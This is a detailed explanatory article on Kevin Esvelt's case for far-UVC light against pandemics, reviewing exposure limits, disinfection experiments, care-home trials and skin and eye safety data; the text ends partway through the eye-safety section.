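# Kevin Esvelt's case for far-UVC light as a defence against pandemics

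## What Esvelt proposes and why

Far-UVC is ultraviolet light with a wavelength of about 200 to 235 nanometres. Like other germicidal ultraviolet light, it inactivates viruses and bacteria, but it hardly penetrates human skin or eyes. Its supporters therefore want to run far-UVC lamps in offices, schools and hospitals while people are present, to disable airborne germs before anyone breathes them in.

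Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the MIT Media Lab, advocates far-UVC lamps as a defence against pandemics. He became known for his work on gene drive, which makes an engineered trait spread by itself through a wild species, and he co-founded SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on preventing biological catastrophes. The physicist David Brenner and his group at Columbia University did much of the early research on far-UVC. They began in the early 2010s, aiming to protect surgical wounds, and published an influential paper on airborne disease in 2018. Esvelt came later as an advocate and organiser, arguing for the lamps on security grounds.

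### The argument of *Delay, Detect, Defend*

Esvelt's argument in *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), a paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, starts from the number of people who could deliberately cause a pandemic. He guessed that 30,000 people with doctorates already had the laboratory skills. He thought they still lacked a credible example of a virus that would spread, and he expected well-meaning research to supply one. He projected that within a decade, tens of thousands of people would be able to start a pandemic alone.

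The usual objection, which Luisa Rodriguez put to Esvelt on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2023, is that laboratory work depends on years of hands-on experience that nobody can get from a written protocol. Esvelt had already argued in a 2022 paper that techniques quickly get easier, and that a typical advance from a leading laboratory comes within reach of undergraduates in about five years. The dispute matters a great deal for how likely an attack is, but less for the lamps, because a lamp that stops an engineered virus also stops a natural one.

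His second premise is that if someone released a virus in several places at once, most of the infections would happen before a vaccine arrived. He told 80,000 Hours that the omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus infected half of Europe and a quarter of the United States in the 100 days after it was first sequenced. The most ambitious vaccine programmes hope to have a new vaccine approved in the same time, and the released virus would spread faster than omicron did.

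The paper's first two remedies gain time. "Delay" covers a treaty against experiments that identify pandemic viruses, liability insurance for catastrophic outcomes, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. "Detect" means sequencing all the genetic material in samples such as aircraft wastewater and looking for anything that grows exponentially. Neither stops a virus already spreading from person to person, so Esvelt also wants physical barriers, which make up most of "Defend". SecureBio, on its *Find out more* page, calls the three-part scheme its founding framework.

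### Active and passive defence

Active defences, as Esvelt calls them, work only if people do something, such as wear a respirator, take a test or stay at home. Of these, he cares most about comfortable powered respirators that need no individual fitting. They would go first to the workers who keep food, water, power, policing and healthcare running, who together with critical manufacturing workers make up about a tenth of the US population. Passive defences, such as ventilation and germicidal light, are part of the building and protect people even if they have never heard of the threat.

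Which kind matters more depends on the pandemic. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Esvelt described a "wildfire" pandemic, one so contagious that nobody can stop it. If it is also very lethal, essential workers fall ill or reasonably refuse to leave home, and the services everyone else depends on fail. Esvelt's answer is to deliver enough respirators early. Frightened people will wear whatever works, so they won't need persuading.

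A "stealth" pandemic spreads widely before it does visible harm. Esvelt's model is HIV, which takes years to cause illness after infection. Even if sequencing detects such a germ, the authorities then have to warn people who feel well. Esvelt guessed that 30% of Americans would believe the warning no matter what and 30% would reject it no matter what. He would still offer respirators to the believers, but equipment that people must choose to wear can't protect those who think the threat is a hoax, and it does nothing in the months before anyone detects the germ. Far-UVC lamps would work in both cases. In *Thoughts on far-UVC after working in the field for 8 months*, a SecureBio employee wrote that the technology's main attraction is that lamps in enough buildings could suppress a pandemic before anyone knew it had begun.

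Esvelt doubts that fear of future pandemics will ever move people to spend on this scale. He thinks employers would pay for the lamps anyway, because lamps that block an unknown virus would also block colds and flu, and employers lose money whenever staff are ill.

Esvelt does not think the older passive defences are enough. Airliners replace their cabin air more than 20 times an hour, and he credits this with making them safer than other indoor spaces during COVID-19. But ventilating ordinary buildings at that rate is expensive and often noisy. Existing germicidal lamps work best under high ceilings. He wrote that neither measure would fully block a highly infectious germ in crowded rooms with low ceilings.

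### How the light works

Physicists divide ultraviolet light into three bands. ISO's *UV-C Devices* (2026), the final draft of a revised international safety standard, puts UV-A at 315 to 400 nanometres, UV-B at 280 to 315 and UV-C at 100 to 280. UV-B causes most sunburn and skin cancer. UV-C is the germicidal band. Its photons break bonds in a germ's DNA or RNA, and a germ with enough damage can no longer multiply.

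Every virus and bacterium has a genome that far-UVC can damage, so the method works without anyone having to identify the germ first. In Columbia University's *New Type of Ultraviolet Light Makes Indoor Air as Safe as Outdoors*, Brenner predicted that far-UVC would work equally well on future COVID-19 variants and on viruses that have yet to emerge. The dose needed varies from germ to germ, so "equally well" is probably a little strong.

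In 1936 the surgeon Deryl Hart began irradiating whole operating rooms with UV-C at Duke University Hospital, and wound infections fell from 11.6% to 0.2%, according to Works in Progress' *Seeing the light*. The conventional source is a mercury lamp that emits light at about 254 nanometres, which can injure skin and eyes, so installers usually aim it across the top of the room, above everyone's heads. Upper-room UV works well against germs that drift on air currents. But as Scientific American's *These UV Devices Could Keep Indoor Air Free of Viruses* explains, it cleans air only once the air has risen into the beam. Two people talking across a table breathe each other's air long before that happens.

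Far-UVC gets round the problem through a quirk of protein chemistry. Below about 230 to 235 nanometres, the peptide bonds that link the building blocks of every protein start to absorb ultraviolet strongly. The outermost layer of skin consists of dead cells packed with protein, and the film of tears over the eye is rich in protein too. Both soak up most of the light before it reaches living cells. A virus or bacterium is far smaller than a human cell and has no such layer, so the light gets through to its genome. Lamps can therefore shine into the space where people breathe. (Esvelt prefers the name "low-wavelength light", because he finds "far-UVC" misleading.)

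Nearly all current far-UVC devices are krypton-chloride (KrCl) lamps. An electric charge passes through a tube of krypton and chlorine gas, much as in a fluorescent light, and the gas emits light, mostly at 222 nanometres. As Vox noted in May 2025, the gas also emits some light at other wavelengths, so the lamps need filters.

### Doses and limits

The dose of far-UVC is the light energy that lands on a given area, in millijoules per square centimetre (mJ/cm²), and equals intensity multiplied by time. The D90 is the dose that inactivates 90% of a given germ. Each further D90 inactivates 90% of what remains, so two leave 1% of the germ active and three leave 0.1%. In general, the surviving fraction is 10^(−dose/D90). Esvelt's 2022 paper gives a D90 of 1 to 2 mJ/cm² for light at 222 nanometres.

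Engineers compare lamps with ventilation using equivalent air changes per hour, the rate of fresh-air supply that would remove infectious germs equally fast. In a well-mixed room, one air change leaves about 37% of the germs behind, so one D90 equals 2.3 air changes. For scale, *Exploring far-UVC* cites the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's recommendation of at least 5 air changes an hour, and a requirement of 20 for operating rooms.

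To make an outbreak shrink, a defence must bring the reproduction number, the average number of people whom one infected person infects, below 1. Esvelt puts omicron's between 4 and 5.5, and cites estimates for measles as high as 18. A defence must prevent more than 80% of infections if the number starts at 5, and more than 94% if it starts at 18. That is hard for any device that works only where someone has installed it. If a fifth of omicron's infections happened in homes without lamps, even perfect lamps everywhere else would barely halt its spread.

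The remaining quantity is the exposure limit, the largest dose that a guideline body advises for a person over an eight-hour day. The International Commission on Non-Ionizing Radiation Protection (ICNIRP) and the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH) both start from a limit of 3 mJ/cm² at 270 nanometres, the most hazardous wavelength. For other wavelengths, they divide that limit by a weighting factor, which is smaller for less hazardous wavelengths. A U.S. Department of Energy (2021) presentation gives a factor of 0.5 at 254 nanometres, the wavelength of conventional lamps, which makes their limit 6 mJ/cm².

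ICNIRP and ACGIH used to set the same limit at 222 nanometres, 23 mJ/cm². O'Mahoney, Wood and colleagues point out in *Potential harm to the skin from unfiltered krypton chloride 'far-ultraviolet-C' lamps* that ACGIH changed its weighting factors in 2022 and ICNIRP did not. Esvelt quotes ICNIRP's 23 and ACGIH's 478 for skin, but leaves out ACGIH's lower limit for eyes. The lamp maker UV Medico gives that limit as 161 (with 479 for skin) in *ACGIH 2021 Threshold Limit Values and Biological Exposure Indices*.

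The table shows how much air cleaning each limit would allow, assuming that the air receives the same steady intensity as the person and that the D90 is 1 to 2 mJ/cm².

| Limit at 222 nm | Dose per day (mJ/cm²) | Average per minute (mJ/cm²) | Equivalent air changes per hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ICNIRP, eyes and skin | 23 | 0.05 | 3 to 7 |
| ACGIH, eyes | 161 | 0.34 | 23 to 46 |
| ACGIH, skin | 479 | 1.0 | 69 to 138 |

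How well the lamps can clean the air depends on which exposure limit applies. They roughly match decent ventilation under ICNIRP's limit and far outdo an operating room's ventilation under ACGIH's skin limit. The eye limit of 161 mJ/cm² may not often restrict ceiling lamps, since Esvelt cites a measurement that eyes receive at most 5.8% of the maximum dose from overhead, which would be about 28 mJ/cm² at the skin limit.

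A building owner also can't just pick the more generous figure. Germany's radiation protection commission (SSK) stated in *Risks of using far-UVC radiation for disinfection in the presence of people* (2023) that workplaces must meet limits based on ICNIRP's. ICNIRP's *Annual Report 2025* lists no revision of its limits for lamps, although ICNIRP is reconsidering long-term limits for lasers below 280 nanometres and finishing guidance on chronic ultraviolet exposure. The new ISO draft, on which voting closed in March 2026, refers to both sets of limits and so doesn't resolve the difference between them.

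Esvelt wants exposure limits raised once research has established what is safe. His reason in 2022 was that even KrCl lamps in every building would probably fail against a new germ as contagious as measles, because so much infection passes directly between people in conversation. To clean that air in time, he would need about 1 mJ/cm² every second, or 28,800 mJ/cm² over a working day, which is 60 times ACGIH's skin limit. He therefore proposes running the lights that high only when sensors detect talking, coughing or sneezing. He calculated that the average person speaks for about 6,400 seconds a day, much of it outdoors, at home or into a device.

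This calculation seems too favourable to the idea. A listener stands under the same light as the speaker, so exposure depends on how long anyone nearby is talking, which in an open-plan office could be most of the day. Esvelt also acknowledged that KrCl lamps can't switch on and off in this way. The plan needs far-UVC LEDs, which would have to become at least 50 times more efficient to compete on the market.

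### What Esvelt has said since 2022

Esvelt writes in the Geneva paper that far-UVC lamps "may provide a solution", but that their ability to block transmission in human populations "remains untested". He asked for animal experiments, followed by trials in which an employer with many sites turns the lamps on at a randomly chosen half of them and tests everyone for infections over a year.

In the 2023 interview he said he was "pretty hopeful" that the lamps would come into wide use. He told 80,000 Hours that the levels "approved in the States" would eliminate 90% of airborne pathogens every minute, about ten times as good as the ventilation on an aircraft. The 90% figure combines the skin limit with the most favourable D90. The aircraft comparison is generous, since removing 90% a minute is equivalent to 138 air changes an hour, about seven times an airliner's 20. The levels he called approved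 are ACGIH's limits, which are professional guidelines, not a government approval. He told Rodriguez that he wanted rigorous safety data and epidemiological studies before wide adoption, and he expected the process to take one or two decades. He also favoured combining intense conventional UV near the ceiling with 222-nanometre light below it.

His strongest statement came in January 2024, in Dylan Matthews's (2024) Vox article *Ultraviolet light can kill almost all the viruses in a room*. He called far-UVC "far and away the most impactful technology" that exists today for protecting people from infectious disease, and said that "so much data" supported this. This contrasts sharply with "untested", and a claim about impact needs the evidence on human infections that he had asked for 14 months earlier.

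Esvelt still argues against relying on medicine, but his emphasis has changed. In 2022 he stressed the slowness of vaccines, and he now stresses an attacker's ability to evade them. In *Why bioweapons are impossible to avoid*, published in October after reports of a researcher's death at a Russian laboratory, Esvelt (2026) argued that vaccines and drugs "will fail miserably against a competent attacker" who can study them and design around them. SecureBio states on its *Physical Defenses* page that it is not currently pursuing any work on far-UVC.

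## How well the light removes germs and prevents infection

Lamps run at ACGIH's skin exposure limit, which averages about 1 mJ/cm² a minute, would inactivate 90% of airborne germs in one to two minutes, based on Esvelt's figure for the dose needed.

The benefit also depends on how well ventilated the room already is. When an infected person keeps breathing out germs, the concentration settles at the level where germs are removed as fast as they are added. If the room has N air changes an hour and the lamps add the equivalent of L more, the concentration falls by a fraction L/(N + L). The table shows this reduction for a room with 3 air changes an hour. The last row is for the intensity that Esvelt wants while people are talking.

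| Steady intensity | Time to inactivate 90% | Fall in airborne germs in the room | Inactivated in one second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ICNIRP limit (23 mJ/cm² a day) | 21 to 42 minutes | 52 to 70% | 0.1 to 0.2% |
| ACGIH eye limit (161) | 3 to 6 minutes | 88 to 94% | 0.6 to 1.3% |
| ACGIH skin limit (479) | 1 to 2 minutes | 96 to 98% | 2 to 4% |
| 1 mJ/cm² every second | 1 to 2 seconds | over 99.9% | 68 to 90% |

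In air that a whole room shares, adding more light soon brings little extra benefit. Tripling the light, from the exposure limit for eyes to the limit for skin, removes only a few more per cent of the germs.

These figures assume that the light is even, that the air mixes well and that every germ has the same D90. Real lamps are brightest directly underneath, so an installer who keeps the brightest spot within the limit will give most of the air much less light than the table assumes.

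The 90% a minute that Esvelt quoted to 80,000 Hours is the best case in the skin-limit row. In the summary of his 2022 paper, he goes further and says that overhead fixtures can remove over 90% "in seconds". Based on his own D90, removing 90% in ten seconds takes 6 to 12 times the intensity that the skin limit allows over a working day, and doing so in one or two seconds takes 60 times. At 60 times that intensity, a person would reach ICNIRP's daily limit in 23 seconds and ACGIH's daily skin limit in eight minutes.

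A chart in the same paper also implies a stronger effect than the text does. It estimates that far-UVC at ICNIRP's limit would eliminate about 80% of germs in aerosols within five minutes, but a D90 of 1 mJ/cm² gives only 42%. The 80% estimate is consistent with a D90 closer to 0.35 mJ/cm², and some later measurements are even lower.

### Bench tests

Brenner's group at Columbia ran the first test on an airborne virus (Welch, Buonanno and colleagues, 2018, *Far-UVC light*). They blew a fine mist of influenza virus through a 4.2-litre box with lamps shining in from one side. Each droplet took about 20 seconds to cross the light. They varied the dose by putting sheets of plastic film in front of the lamps, then checked how many cultured cells the virus could still infect. A dose of 2 mJ/cm² inactivated more than 95% of the virus. The fitted curve implies a D90 of about 1.3 mJ/cm², well inside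 Esvelt's range.

This experiment tested the virus's sensitivity under close to ideal conditions. A steady stream carried every droplet through the beam, which was about six times as intense as the skin limit allows for an eight-hour exposure.

The same laboratory later found much greater sensitivity to the light. *Far-UVC light (222 nm) efficiently and safely inactivates airborne human coronaviruses* (Buonanno, Welch and colleagues, 2020) reported that doses of 1.7 and 1.2 mJ/cm² inactivated 99.9% of two common-cold coronaviruses, which implies D90s of roughly 0.6 and 0.4 mJ/cm². *222 nm far-UVC light markedly reduces the level of infectious airborne virus* (Buonanno, Kleiman and colleagues, 2024) reported D90s of 0.19 mJ/cm² for one of those coronaviruses, 0.98 for a mouse norovirus and 0.11 for influenza.

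That last figure is about a twelfth of the 2018 one, for the same strain of influenza. The 2024 analysis used a more complicated curve, but that can't explain the gap, because at a dose of 0.8 mJ/cm² the 2018 curve predicts that 24% of the virus stays active and the 2024 curve predicts about 1%.

The discrepancy matters a lot for Esvelt's case. If the D90 of 0.11 is right, far-UVC at ICNIRP's limit would be equivalent to almost 60 air changes an hour against influenza, compared with 3 to 7 using the older figures. Lamps at the skin limit would inactivate 90% of the virus in about seven seconds, so the claim "in seconds" would be true for influenza after all. For now, influenza's D90 is uncertain by a factor of ten, even though the virus is well studied.

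A single D90 also doesn't show whether some of the germs are more resistant than others. In the 2024 tests, about 8.5% of the norovirus was much harder to inactivate than the rest. Twice the D90, here about 2 mJ/cm², would normally leave 1% of a germ active, but on the fitted curve, reaching 1% takes about 6 mJ/cm².

A new germ may be less sensitive to far-UVC than influenza is. Buonanno and colleagues cite evidence, some of it from the 1960s, that a virus's proteins absorb much of the energy at these wavelengths and pass the damage on to its genome. If so, sensitivity would depend on the virus's proteins as well as its DNA or RNA.

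### Tests in whole rooms

Eadie, Hiwar and colleagues (2022) report the best controlled test in a full-sized room in *Far-UVC (222 nm) efficiently inactivates an airborne pathogen in a room-sized chamber*. They fixed five filtered KrCl lamps to the ceiling of a 32-cubic-metre chamber at the University of Leeds, ventilated it at 3 air changes an hour and released the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* continuously to simulate an infected person sitting in the corner. After an hour they began sampling the air, and 50 minutes later they switched the lamps on.

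With all five lamps at full strength, live airborne bacteria fell by 98.4% in under five minutes. By the formula above, that is equivalent to 184 extra air changes an hour (uncertainty range 128 to 322). At a tenth of full strength, bacteria fell by 92%, equivalent to about 35 air changes an hour, and at a hundredth they fell by only 29%. A portable air cleaner would add 6 to 16 air changes an hour in the same chamber.

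Eadie and colleagues describe the full-strength test as consistent with ACGIH's skin limit, but the result doesn't confirm the simple calculation, which gives 69 to 138 air changes at that limit. The eight-hour dose was 415 mJ/cm² directly under a lamp but averaged only 58 to 78 across the room. At that average, a D90 of 1 to 2 mJ/cm² gives between 8 and 22 air changes, so the lamps did about ten times better than expected from the bench figures. The gap was wider still in the dimmed test.

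The chamber was a favourable setting in other ways, because its air mixed well, the researchers had fitted diffusers to spread the light, and nobody was inside. Eadie and colleagues warn that the reduction could be much smaller in larger rooms with poorer mixing. But in their bench comparison, *S. aureus* was harder to inactivate than influenza or coronaviruses, so the lamps may work better against those viruses.

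Testing in an occupied room is harder, because researchers can't release a germ among people and natural levels vary from hour to hour. Buonanno and colleagues got around this by measuring a norovirus that laboratory mice commonly carry and that doesn't harm humans. Staff fill the air with it when they empty used bedding from the cages. The team installed four ceiling lamps in Columbia's cage-cleaning room and switched them on in alternate weeks for four months while the staff worked as usual. Infectious virus in the air samples fell by 99.8%.

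The room already had 36 air changes an hour, so taken literally, the result means that the lamps added 14,800 more. The researchers don't believe this figure, because the air mixed badly and the sampler stood across the room from the main exhaust. Correcting for poor mixing lowers their estimate to 1,480, with a range from 200 to 3,600. Even 1,480 is about 200 times what the norovirus's bench D90 predicts from the average light in the room. They suggest that droplets tumbling through a room may be more vulnerable than droplets in a smooth stream, or that the bench chamber underestimates sensitivity, but this hasn't been settled.

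Both room tests beat the prediction, which is encouraging. But the model was wrong by a factor of 10 in one room and 200 in the other, so a building's owner can't use it to work out how many lamps to buy. The evidence from hospitals is also thin. In a scoping review, PreMiEr (2026), a microbiome engineering centre based at Duke University, concluded that far-UVC can reduce germs in hospital air and on surfaces, but found the studies inconsistent, mostly short and mostly done outside routine care.

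### Whether cleaner air means fewer infections

None of these experiments counted infections. People also catch germs at close range, by touch and in places without lamps, so cutting airborne bacteria by 98% could reduce illness by much less.

Esvelt proposed animal experiments in which researchers would house infected and healthy animals together, with and without the lamps, to measure the effect on different germs and routes of transmission. Eadie and colleagues describe a precedent that used conventional germicidal UV. The experiment exposed guinea pigs to air from tuberculosis patients, and 35% of the animals became infected without upper-room UV, compared with 9.5% with it.

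Esvelt thought long-haul commercial or military ships would be especially informative for the randomised trial, which would run lamps at ACGIH's limits, because crews have few contacts elsewhere. An office worker protected all day can still catch flu from a child at home, which makes the lamps look less effective than they would be if every building had them.

Randomisation matters because a good outcome on its own proves little. Esvelt told 80,000 Hours that his laboratory ran 20 air purifiers during COVID-19, enough to match an airliner's ventilation, and had no infections, but his staff also wore masks.

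Researchers have so far run their trials in care homes, where infections are frequent and residents rarely leave. The trial closest to Esvelt's design took place in Nova Scotia, and *Preventing Respiratory Viral Illness Invisibly (PRiVII)* (Nix, Meeker and colleagues, 2024) describes its protocol. The researchers randomly assigned "neighbourhoods" of 18 to 36 residents to far-UVC lamps or to identical-looking lamps that gave only visible light. Neither residents nor staff knew which they had. Nurses checked residents daily for signs of infection, including sudden confusion or loss of mobility, because frail people often have no cough or fever. They took nasal swabs when they suspected an infection. The first lamps met the old exposure limit of 23 mJ/cm², and the team later replaced them with brighter ones that ACGIH's new limits allowed.

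The trial recorded only 30 infections among 178 participants in its first year. Nix and colleagues calculated that they would need between 470 and 968 people to detect a 30% reduction, even before accounting for outbreaks shared within a neighbourhood. They added a third home and another year. *Preventing Respiratory Viral Illness Invisibly*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, gives the trial's completion date as May 2025, and the copy at ClinicalTrials.Veeva lists 550 participants but no results.

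The trial has not yet reported results, and a null finding would be hard to interpret. The lamps hung only in common areas, where residents spend three or four hours a day, and staff moved freely between neighbourhoods, so the trial could easily miss a reduction of 10 or 20%.

*The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections* (Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues, 2026) reports a Danish trial that followed 635 residents of 12 care homes for six months. Ten homes carried on as usual, one had lamps in its common rooms, and one had them in common rooms and bedrooms. The lamps kept within ICNIRP's limit. The rate of infections treated in hospital was 88% lower in the home with lamps only in common rooms than in the ten ordinary homes, though that figure rests on a single home.

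The lamps probably didn't cause this. The home with more lamps had a reduction of only 31%, with a confidence interval running from a 77% reduction to a doubling. The researchers didn't assign homes at random, and each lamp group had only one home, so anything peculiar to that home looks like an effect of the light. The home with the larger reduction had younger residents, and its staff cleaned the common rooms daily, compared with weekly in the other lamp home.

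The pattern across types of infection is also suspicious. The 88% fall covers urinary and bloodstream infections as well as respiratory ones, but respiratory infections alone fell by less, 82%. Kristensen and colleagues note that urinary infections typically come from a patient's own bacteria, which lamps can't stop, so something other than cleaner air must have reduced the non-respiratory infections. The lamps' manufacturer, UV Medico, is also among the authors' affiliations. Kristensen and colleagues call the results preliminary and want a randomised trial.

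It is also unclear from the trial how much the lamps cleaned the air. Their average intensity was about 1 microwatt per square centimetre. Based on Esvelt's D90 (the dose needed to inactivate 90% of a germ), that is equivalent to adding 4 to 8 air changes an hour. But Kristensen and colleagues place that intensity within the range that gave the equivalent of 35 to 184 air changes an hour in the Leeds chamber.

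The strongest published trial tested conventional upper-room UV. Flinders University's *Spotlight on technology to protect older Australians from respiratory infections* (2025) lists the four South Australian care homes where Andrew Shoubridge and colleagues ran it. They divided each home into paired zones. Under the trial's protocol, *Prevention of SARS-CoV-2 (COVID-19) transmission in residential aged care using ultraviolet light*, each zone would have the lamps on or off for six weeks, then a two-week break, then six weeks of the opposite setting. This design compares each zone with itself, which removes the main weakness of the Danish trial.

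Zones in the care facilities averaged 3.81 respiratory infections per six-week cycle with the lamps on and 4.17 with them off, a difference of 9%. *Germicidal UV Lights In Common Areas Of Long-Term Elder Care Facilities* (2025), a news summary from the American Society for Clinical Pathology, reported this as no reduction. It also mentions that the researchers afterwards devised a secondary analysis, which pooled all the cycles and found 0.32 fewer infections a week with the lamps on.

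Opinions of the trial depend on which analysis people emphasise. Shoubridge and Rogers (2026), in *How ultraviolet light could reduce respiratory infection in aged care*, describe a significant reduction in cumulative infections. Michael Klompas, a Harvard researcher, wrote in a commentary quoted by Facilities Dive that the data on air cleaning so far "show a limited impact on preventing infections". Klompas's view seems more accurate, because the main comparison is the one the researchers can't have chosen after seeing the data.

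How far this counts against far-UVC is debatable. The main reason to prefer far-UVC is that it treats the air between two people, which upper-room lamps don't. But the Australian lamps, like those in Nova Scotia, were only in common areas, and far-UVC lamps in the same places would also miss infections that spread in bedrooms and during personal care.

### Infection at close range

In conversation, one person's breath reaches the other within seconds, before ventilation can dilute it much. Far-UVC lamps shine on this air but have very little time to act. As the table shows, one second of far-UVC at ACGIH's skin limit inactivates only 2 to 4% of germs with a D90 of 1 to 2 mJ/cm². With the 2024 figure for influenza, the share would be a little over a quarter. In Esvelt's own chart, the figure for respiratory droplets is about 5% at the skin limit and 90% with his much brighter speech-activated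 light.

The lamps' value in a pandemic therefore depends heavily on how much infection happens at close range. Suppose that every place where people meet has lamps at the skin limit, which remove 97% of the germs in shared air but only 3% of those passing directly between talkers. If half of all infections happen at close range, the lamps prevent half of all infections. They could prevent 80% only if less than about a fifth of infections happened at close range. The trials so far haven't measured this share.

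Even a large reduction in transmission may not be enough to stop an outbreak. If lamps cut transmission by 75%, a reproduction number of 3 would fall to 0.75 and the outbreak would die out. A reproduction number of 5 would fall to 1.25, so the outbreak would keep growing, but far more slowly. Starting from one case, the tenth round of infection would produce about nine new cases, compared with nearly ten million without the lamps if enough people remained susceptible. A reproduction number of 18, which measles might have, would fall only to 4.5, about the same as omicron's initial reproduction number.

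Esvelt suggested in the 80,000 Hours interview that lamps at current American limits might suppress something as contagious as omicron. This is possible if most transmission happens through shared air and nearly every building, including homes, has lamps, but no trial has come close to showing it.

The lamps don't have to stop an outbreak on their own, though. Once they have cut the number of people each case infects from 5 to 1.25, any other measure that prevents a little over 20% of the remaining infections will make the outbreak shrink. If that number is still 4.5, other measures must prevent 78% of the remaining infections, a larger cut than the lamps were assumed to achieve.

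## Safety for skin, eyes and indoor air

Brighter lamps would prevent more infection at close range, so Esvelt's plan depends on how much far-UVC people can receive every day without harm. In 2022 Esvelt wrote that the existing studies suggested the light was "exceptionally safe". He thought ACGIH had set a cautious skin limit only because there were few studies.

### Skin

The longest animal experiment he cites is by Welch and colleagues, who published it in full in 2023. They kept 96 hairless mice in four groups for 66 weeks. Three groups spent eight hours a day, five days a week, under filtered KrCl lamps, at average doses of about 55, 130 and 400 mJ/cm² a day, and the fourth received no far-UVC. The researchers found no skin cancers and no increase in other skin lesions.

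This is good evidence against a large cancer risk, but the experiment was too small to detect a modest one. If the groups were equal, 24 mice received the highest dose, and finding no cancers among them is compatible with a true rate of up to about 12%. The highest dose was also slightly below ACGIH's skin limit of 479 mJ/cm², so the experiment doesn't establish a safety margin above that limit. A person exposed to the limit every working day would reach those mice's total dose in about 276 working days.

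In *Long-term Effects of 222-nm ultraviolet radiation C Sterilizing Lamps on Mice*, Yamano, Kunisada and colleagues (2020) used a more sensitive animal, a mouse that lacks a gene for repairing ultraviolet damage to DNA. These mice developed no tumours after ten weeks of exposure, but they received at most 100 mJ/cm² twice a week. At least one author is affiliated with Ushio, which makes far-UVC lamps.

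The human exposure of 18,000 mJ/cm² involved one person, a fair-skinned man of 37. *Extreme Exposure to Filtered Far-UVC* (Eadie, Barnard and colleagues, 2021) describes how he shone a filtered lamp on small patches of his forearms for up to 50 minutes at a time. His skin didn't redden within 24 hours at any dose. At 6,000 mJ/cm² and above it turned yellow for several hours, and stripping off the outermost layer with tape removed the colour.

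Esvelt adds that there was no observable DNA damage in replicating cells. Eadie and colleagues didn't measure DNA damage in this experiment, so the finding probably comes from their separate test on two people. That test used a dose of about 6,000 mJ/cm², and the little damage they found was in the upper layers of the skin.

Esvelt also understates his own case when he writes that ACGIH's skin limit is "nearly 20 times" below the highest dose a volunteer has received without apparent harm. The correct figure is about 38, and none of the man's four doses was close to 20 times the limit. Esvelt may have confused this ratio with that of ACGIH's skin limit to ICNIRP's, which is about 21. The figure of 38 compares one session on one man's forearm with a dose that people would receive every working day for decades, so it isn't a safety factor in the usual sense.

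In their critical review *On the Use of Far-UVC Radiation for Disinfection*, Udovicic, Sperfeld and colleagues (2026) accept that the mouse studies point to no increase in skin cancer. They object that nobody has done long-term studies in people, and that the short-term studies leave out those most likely to be vulnerable. Infants have an outer skin layer about 30% thinner than adults', and there are no good data on injured skin. A 2025 study began to fill one gap by testing patients with light-sensitive skin conditions, though the researchers looked only for reddening. None of the patients reacted to 222-nanometre light at doses up to ICNIRP's limit, although 32 of 46 reacted to ultraviolet at 335 nanometres.

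Far-UVC also kills the bacteria that normally live on skin, and Esvelt asked for research on this. In a trial on 20 volunteers, a single dose of 500 mJ/cm² cut the average number of bacterial colonies in skin samples from about seven to almost none. Half an hour later, the average was still below one. Nobody knows whether repeating this dose daily would matter.

The reassuring results apply only to lamps with good filters. In an earlier human test, an unfiltered KrCl lamp reddened skin at 40 to 50 mJ/cm², about a tenth of ACGIH's skin limit, even though only 3% of its ultraviolet output was above 250 nanometres. In *Exposure of Human Skin Models to KrCl Excimer Lamps*, Buonanno, Welch and Brenner (2021) compared filtered and unfiltered lamps on laboratory-grown skin. The unfiltered lamp damaged DNA at doses where the filtered lamp caused no significant increase in damage. Udovicic and colleagues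 point out that nobody has studied how well the filters last.

They don't carry over to Esvelt's preferred LEDs either, if those emit at longer wavelengths. In a 2026 experiment on donated human skin, 100 mJ/cm² damaged DNA in 45% of the cells in the skin's upper layer at 254 nanometres, 8% at 233 and none at 222. When another team gave volunteers 60 mJ/cm² at 233 nanometres on four consecutive days, damage built up faster than the skin repaired it. In *Thoughts on far-UVC after working in the field for 8 months*, a SecureBio employee saw a case for about 230 nanometres, because LEDs look more promising there and the light makes less ozone and gets further into large droplets of saliva. But light at that wavelength also gets further into skin.

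### Eyes

Esvelt's statement that 3,500 mJ/cm² had no visible effect on rats' eyes is consistent with the published threshold. A Japanese group led by Sachiko Kaidzu found damage to the rat cornea only above 5,000 mJ/cm² at 222 nanometres, compared with 20 mJ/cm² at 254 nanometres. These were single exposures lasting minutes, and the researchers examined the eyes a day later.

An eye can also show no visible effect from a dose that has damaged its DNA. Kaidzu's group later examined the limbus, the rim of the cornea, which contains the stem cells that renew the cornea's surface. They found moderate DNA damage throughout the limbus at 2,500 mJ/cm², and strong damage that extended to its deepest cells at 5,000 mJ/cm².

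Esvelt attributes the eye's protection partly to the protein-rich tear film, but this is probably wrong. The SecureBio employee reported unpublished evidence that tears offer almost no protection. The tear film is only 3 to 5 micrometres thick and mostly water, while the dead outer layer of skin is about 16 micrometres thick and packed with protein. Udovicic and colleagues cite an estimate that about 80% of far-UVC can pass through tears. The cornea's surface cells absorb most of the light that gets through. These cells are alive, unlike the skin's outer layer, but the eye sheds them within a day or two.

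Zamudio Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Corneal safety assessment of germicidal far UV-C radiation*, tested how deeply far-UVC damages the cornea. In donated human corneas, 40 mJ/cm² at 222 nanometres damaged DNA in about 60% of the cells in the surface layer and 5% of those in the front of the tissue beneath. Storage had thinned the surface layer to about half its normal thickness, so these figures overstate the risk. In their simulation of an intact cornea, damaging light reached the middle of the surface layer. Their tests on laboratory-grown corneal tissue are more worrying for daily use. Four doses of 150 mJ/cm², two hours apart, left about twice as much damage as one dose, and the tissue showed no significant repair of the main type of damage within 24 hours of a single dose.

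In an ordinary room, the brow and eyelids shade the eyes from ceiling lamps. Esvelt's figure for the eyes, at most 5.8% of the maximum skin dose, comes from a mannequin in the position where its eyes received the most light. That is a reasonable worst case for someone upright and facing forwards, but it doesn't cover a patient lying in bed, a baby in a pram or anyone looking up at the lamp.

The human studies are reassuring at low doses, but very small:

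- Sugihara and colleagues (2025), in *Ocular safety of 222-nm far-ultraviolet-c full-room germicidal irradiation*, followed four people for 36 months and found no eye disease caused by ultraviolet. They spent about five and a half hours a week under the lamps, within ICNIRP's limit. In the study's first year, when there were six participants, five wore glasses.
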